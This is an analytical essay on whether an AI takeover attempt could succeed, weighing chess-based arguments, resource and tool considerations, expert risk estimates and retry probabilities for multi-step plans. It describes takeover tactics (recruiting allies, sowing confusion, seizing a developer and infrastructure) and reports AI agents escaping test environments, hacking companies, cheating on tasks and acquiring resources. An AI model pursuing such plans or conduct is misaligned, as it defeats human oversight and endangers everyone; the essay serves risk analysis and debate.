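A good enough forecaster could serve as the simulator that open domains lack. A planner could ask it what would happen under each of a thousand plans and choose the best. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI already equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, and he puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. One example he gives is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

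Such forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens. If the Democrats win and the market crashes, nobody can observe whether it would have crashed anyway. A model might also learn that two events tend to occur together without learning whether one causes the other, and this would not hurt its record on ordinary questions. Choosing the plan it rates highest out of a thousand would then favour plans whose effects it overestimates, as with the engineer's faulty simulator.

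When a decision can be repeated, an experiment can measure how well each option works, as the score does in a game. A charity can randomly assign donors to receive one of two appeals, then compare the donations with the forecasts. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty can't run such an experiment because it can't repeat the decision.

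## Takeover: a strategy that cannot be rehearsed as a whole

An AI takeover is another event that nobody can test by experiment. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems are in charge and pursue their own goals. A president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

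We have no direct evidence about whether an AI takeover attempt would succeed, because no AI has tried and nobody could run a realistic trial. People who expect a takeover and people who think it far-fetched both have to argue from its components, such as hacking, persuasion and planning. Whether an AI would want to take over is a separate question. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists whether it would succeed as an open question in its own right.

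### The argument from chess

The best-known argument that a takeover would succeed comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They summarize the argument on the book's website in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Someone who could predict every move of the chess program Stockfish 17 would have to play at least as well as Stockfish, yet anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human. They argue that a smarter AI's actions are likewise harder to predict, but that it is easier to predict that the AI will achieve its goals.

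Chess ratings show how confident the prediction can be. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Recent versions of Stockfish are rated roughly 3,550, and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, has been rated about 2,850. The 700-point difference gives Carlsen an expected score of 1.7%. This figure is rough because the two ratings come from separate pools of players, but a spectator who can't guess a single move can still safely predict that Stockfish would win a match.

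People who warn of an AI takeover are often challenged to say exactly how it would happen. If the argument is right, their failure to name a plan is only weak evidence that no plan exists. The outcome could be easy to foresee even if the anticipation claim, one of the three at the start of this report, failed completely.

But people know that Stockfish is stronger because it has already won a huge number of chess games. No AI has a record of winning takeovers, so anyone who applies the argument has to infer the AI's strength from its record at other things. The inference needs four conditions, all of which hold when Stockfish plays a human:

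- Skill gap: the AI is far more skilled than its opponents.
- Headroom: the best human play is well below the best possible play.
- Comparable resources: neither side starts with an overwhelming material advantage.
- A contest of skill: better decisions reliably lead to victory.

### Skill and headroom outside chess

Today's models are not far better than people at everything, and researchers disagree about when they might be. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo considered the difference between their forecasts fairly small, because either figure is high enough to require a plan.

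An AI would not need to be better than people at everything to take over. The online post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a chess position in which Stockfish recommended a line as winning, although it led only to a draw. Stockfish still easily beats every human player. Such a weakness matters when an opponent knows about it and can steer the game towards it, as people did with KataGo. People who can study copies of an AI in advance might find similar weaknesses, but they would also need an opportunity to use them.

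It is hard to judge how much better than you someone could be at a skill. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is a parable about Mr. Humman, one of the best chess players in a small town, who believes he has reached the top tier of the game. He hears that a visitor hasn't lost once at the local club, but he isn't worried, because the visitor has mostly beaten people he could beat himself. The story illustrates the mistake but doesn't show that politicians and generals are making it. Nobody has measured how much room there is to surpass the best humans at seizing and holding power. On the most closely related skills that researchers have measured, AI beat expert persuaders in text conversations but only matched teams of professional forecasters.

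### Starting without a queen

Chess players often even out a game by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts with a piece missing. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman's rule of thumb is that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Chess books usually count a knight as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. The table applies these values to a program rated 3,500 playing a grandmaster rated 2,500.

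| Piece the program gives up | Its effective rating | Its expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,500 | 99.7% |
| Knight | 2,900 | 91% |
| Rook | 2,500 | 50% |
| Queen | 1,700 | 1% |

By this estimate, a 1,000-point advantage in skill is worth a rook. A far stronger player can therefore lose to a weaker one who starts with enough extra material. Someone who doubts that AI could take over can point out that people start with control of the armies, the power stations and the data centers that run the AI.

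The estimate probably exaggerates the effect of large handicaps. An ordinary chess program chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so without a queen it rates every line as losing and has little basis for choosing one that would confuse a human. Programs trained to play at odds learn to keep the position complicated, and they have won many fast games against strong players. But they needed a lot of practice at odds games, and an AI could not practice takeovers in the same way.

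Resources outside chess can also change hands. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who disagrees with the book, expects AI models to become deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure if progress continues. He accepts that if they all suddenly turned malicious at once by then, they could do an arbitrary amount of damage. People would have given the models these resources themselves, because the models were useful.

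### Opponents with AI tools of their own

Barak and Ben Edelman had earlier argued, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, that the real contest would be between AI that makes its own long-term plans and people with powerful AI that has short-term goals, not between AI and unaided humans. They count writing software or designing a bridge as a short-term goal, because people can judge the finished product on its merits. A company's ten-year strategy is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess it confidently until it has played out.

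Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs all of the other. They expect the AI chief executive to have little advantage, if any. An AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase market share. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, makes sense only as part of a vast tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in a world as unpredictable as ours, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly.

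They claim that, in general, extra intelligence helps less as the time horizon lengthens. Sophisticated weather models are much more accurate than simple ones over a few days, but the advantage shrinks further ahead, until neither predicts better than the seasonal average.

Barak and Edelman also use data from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average. This evidence is weak because the scores cover only the human range and companies also choose leaders for other traits. Average scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 among heads of the smallest firms to 0.6 and then 0.85. If intelligence mattered less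 in jobs that involve more people, one would expect them to fall.

Another claim is that training is harder in the world than in a game, because a system can't easily start over after a failure. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.5% of 50-step attempts produce a success to learn from. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model and training by trial and error had achieved little outside games. Models trained that way now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so "short-term" covers much longer tasks than it did then. A day is still very short compared with the years that a company strategy or a political campaign can take.

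A commenter under the essay objects that an AI needs to find only one plan with a large advantage, so the essay would have to show that no such plan exists. The objection is a fair reply to the title, which rules out a takeover by elaborate strategy, but the essay itself claims only that existing evidence does not support the idea of such a takeover.

The point about tools is harder to answer, and chess supports it. A person who copies Stockfish's moves plays as well as Stockfish. The skill gap therefore depends on whether people have AI nearly as good as the AI they are facing, and whether they can trust it. Barak argues in his reply to the book that progress has been continuous, so people's defences improve along with the threat. This is less reassuring if AI speeds up AI research, because one company's newest system could then be far ahead of what everyone else uses. The defences would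 also fail if the defenders' AI shared the attacker's goals.

### How far ahead anyone can plan

Some writers conclude from this unpredictability that even a superhuman intelligence would have only a limited advantage. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that unpredictability sets limits but replies that people may be far from them.

Sotala estimates how much room there is to improve on human experts by looking at what makes them good. Psychologists have found that experts usually recognise a situation as familiar and know what to expect, what to watch and what to do, so they seldom compare a long list of options. In one case, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because the kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and barely affected by water. The floor then collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he did not know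 about. In an unfamiliar situation, experts also mentally simulate how things might develop. Sotala thinks AI could do both better than people, by recognising more patterns and simulating more possibilities, and concludes that nobody can rule out a fairly rapid rise in its real-world abilities.

His own evidence suggests a difficulty. Experts become good only when they get useful feedback, and he reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots perform well, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers perform badly. People who have to anticipate how a government will act look much more like the second group. If that group performs badly because it gets so little feedback, there may be plenty of room to do better, but an AI would be held back by the same shortage unless it could learn from far fewer examples.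 If the cause is that the events are unpredictable, no one could do much better.

An agent also doesn't always need to predict far ahead. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI argues that speed of control, quality of prediction and power to intervene can substitute for one another, as they do in plasma control. In a takeover, this would weaken the objection from chaos but strengthen the one from resources. An AI that could not foresee a government's reaction would have to respond to it quickly and forcefully, which requires power the AI may not have.

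### Waiting for experiments

Some sceptics think the bottleneck is physical work. The online post *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* describes their view that no AI could invent a powerful new technology from existing data and use it successfully the first time. They think it would have to experiment at length, giving people many chances to notice and stop it.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that faster thinking does not speed everything up equally. If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, and no vehicle can cut it below one hour. But they argue that thought can often replace a test. A good reasoner may see that old observations already contain the answer, run many quick tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever theory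 is true. For example, engineers designed the first GPS satellites to run their clocks with or without Einstein's correction, so they did not have to settle beforehand whether it was needed.

They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget because researchers kept improving the slowest steps. That project had a fixed goal and a known way to measure progress, so it is a favourable example. The protein designs described earlier are a better guide to current abilities. Claude reduced the number of experiments needed for each success, but experiments were still necessary.

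How much this slows a takeover depends on whether the plan has to wait for laboratory work on a new technology or can use existing computers, money and institutions.

### Christiano's warnings

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto and a long interview. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells reports that he opened by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

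*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an estimate by Paul Christiano, whose own words were less exact. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, the two figures imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover once it exists. These are one expert's judgements, not measurements, although few people know the field better.

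The warnings depend very little on a surprising strategy. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano described an AI recruiting human allies, exploiting conflicts between people and creating confusion about who was responsible for events. Human politicians and rebels have long done all three. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario from the interview, in which AI agents gain control of the company that made them, multiply into billions of highly capable copies, take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the government. The scenario is alarming because of the number and ability of the copies.

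Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's main short-term concern is that AI is automating its own development, which could rapidly increase the quality and quantity of the work going into it. In terms of the chess argument, he expects the skill gap to open very quickly. He also argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to compete with, so he evidently does not think its lack of practice in the world would protect them for long.

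If he is right, it matters little whether a program could find a Move 37 in politics, because a player with enough extra pieces can win with ordinary moves. Doubts about how much AI can accelerate its own development are a greater challenge to his warnings. If the acceleration is smaller than he fears, people will have more time to improve their defences and fewer capable copies to defend against.

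### Ten untried steps

An AI could practise parts of a takeover plan separately. Developers already train models to break into copies of networks, and models talk to millions of people every day. But there is no copy of a government that has just discovered an attack, so the AI could not practise using the parts together.

Experts sometimes act out such events in wargames. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might develop, drew on wargames, expert consultation and repeated rewriting. It has two endings that follow from roughly the same premises, one in which the race to build AI continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows down. A wargame can reveal possibilities that its designers overlooked, but it simulates events poorly because the players have to guess how real institutions would respond.

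The lack of a full rehearsal might lower a plan's chance of success. If an untried plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If every failed step allows one independent retry, each step works with probability 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and the whole plan works about 90% of the time.

| After a failed step | Chance that each step works | Chance that all ten work |
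|---|---|---|
| The attempt is over | 90% | 35% |
| Half the time, one retry is possible | 94.5% | 57% |
| One retry is always possible | 99% | 90% |

Retries matter even more when the steps are less reliable. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the plan works about 3% of the time without retries and 39% with them.

Practising each part until it worked 99% of the time would help exactly as much as a guaranteed retry. But each step changes the conditions for the next, so a step that worked 99% of the time in practice may work much less often once people are alert. Retries may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. If the AI has misunderstood how an army makes decisions, trying again won't help until it corrects the misunderstanding.

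A capable planner would also look for a plan with fewer untried steps. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of working, all three work 73% of the time, even without retries. The dangerous plan may therefore be short and rather dull, and any surprise may come from how few steps it needs.

### Who can survive a failure

The dispute depends largely on which side can recover from a failure. An AI whose first failed step leads people to shut it down has the 35% chance of success, while one that can recover has something closer to 90%. People, in turn, may have to stop more than one attempt. If they learned nothing from earlier attempts, five independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance that at least one succeeded.

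Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people will get to learn from a safety failure once AI is able to kill everyone. Their book argues that engineers can test their safety methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it. A passage from the book's website, quoted in the discussion below Barak's reply, compares this to testing a colleague called Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. Bob may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still throw him out.

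Barak answers that there will be many Bobs. One generation of AI will do an intern's work, the next a manager's, and a later one might run a town and then a province. For disaster to come without warning, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks it much more likely that people will see larger and larger failures, and that if disaster still comes, they will have had "many shots and missed them all".

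Barak's critics make a good point about the last stage. People can catch and study only the AI systems that are bad at hiding their aims, and these may differ from the ones that are good at it. If they do, improvements made after each failure would face their first real test when people could no longer survive a failure. But another participant notes that an AI might attempt a takeover early, with only a 10% chance of success, because it expected stronger rivals to replace it. That would give people the warning Barak expects.

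A comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* calls taking over the world "a two-place function", because success depends on what people and other AI systems do as well as on the AI's ability. There may be a wide range of ability levels at which AI outperforms experts but still can't take over alone, and what happens in that range depends on how people respond.

The year's events give some evidence about that response. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, reports that AI agents at OpenAI began to break out of their test environments in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. The agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, but the account does not describe an attempt to take over anything larger. OpenAI first disclosed the incidents at the end of July, and an investigation in August found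 them more serious than the company had indicated.

This was the kind of visible, survivable failure that Barak predicted. But a participant in the discussion of his reply had already complained that developers patch individual failures without fixing their cause. Outsiders also didn't hear about the agents for roughly two months, so they could do nothing about them in that time. In a takeover attempt, a similar delay could give the AI time to try again.
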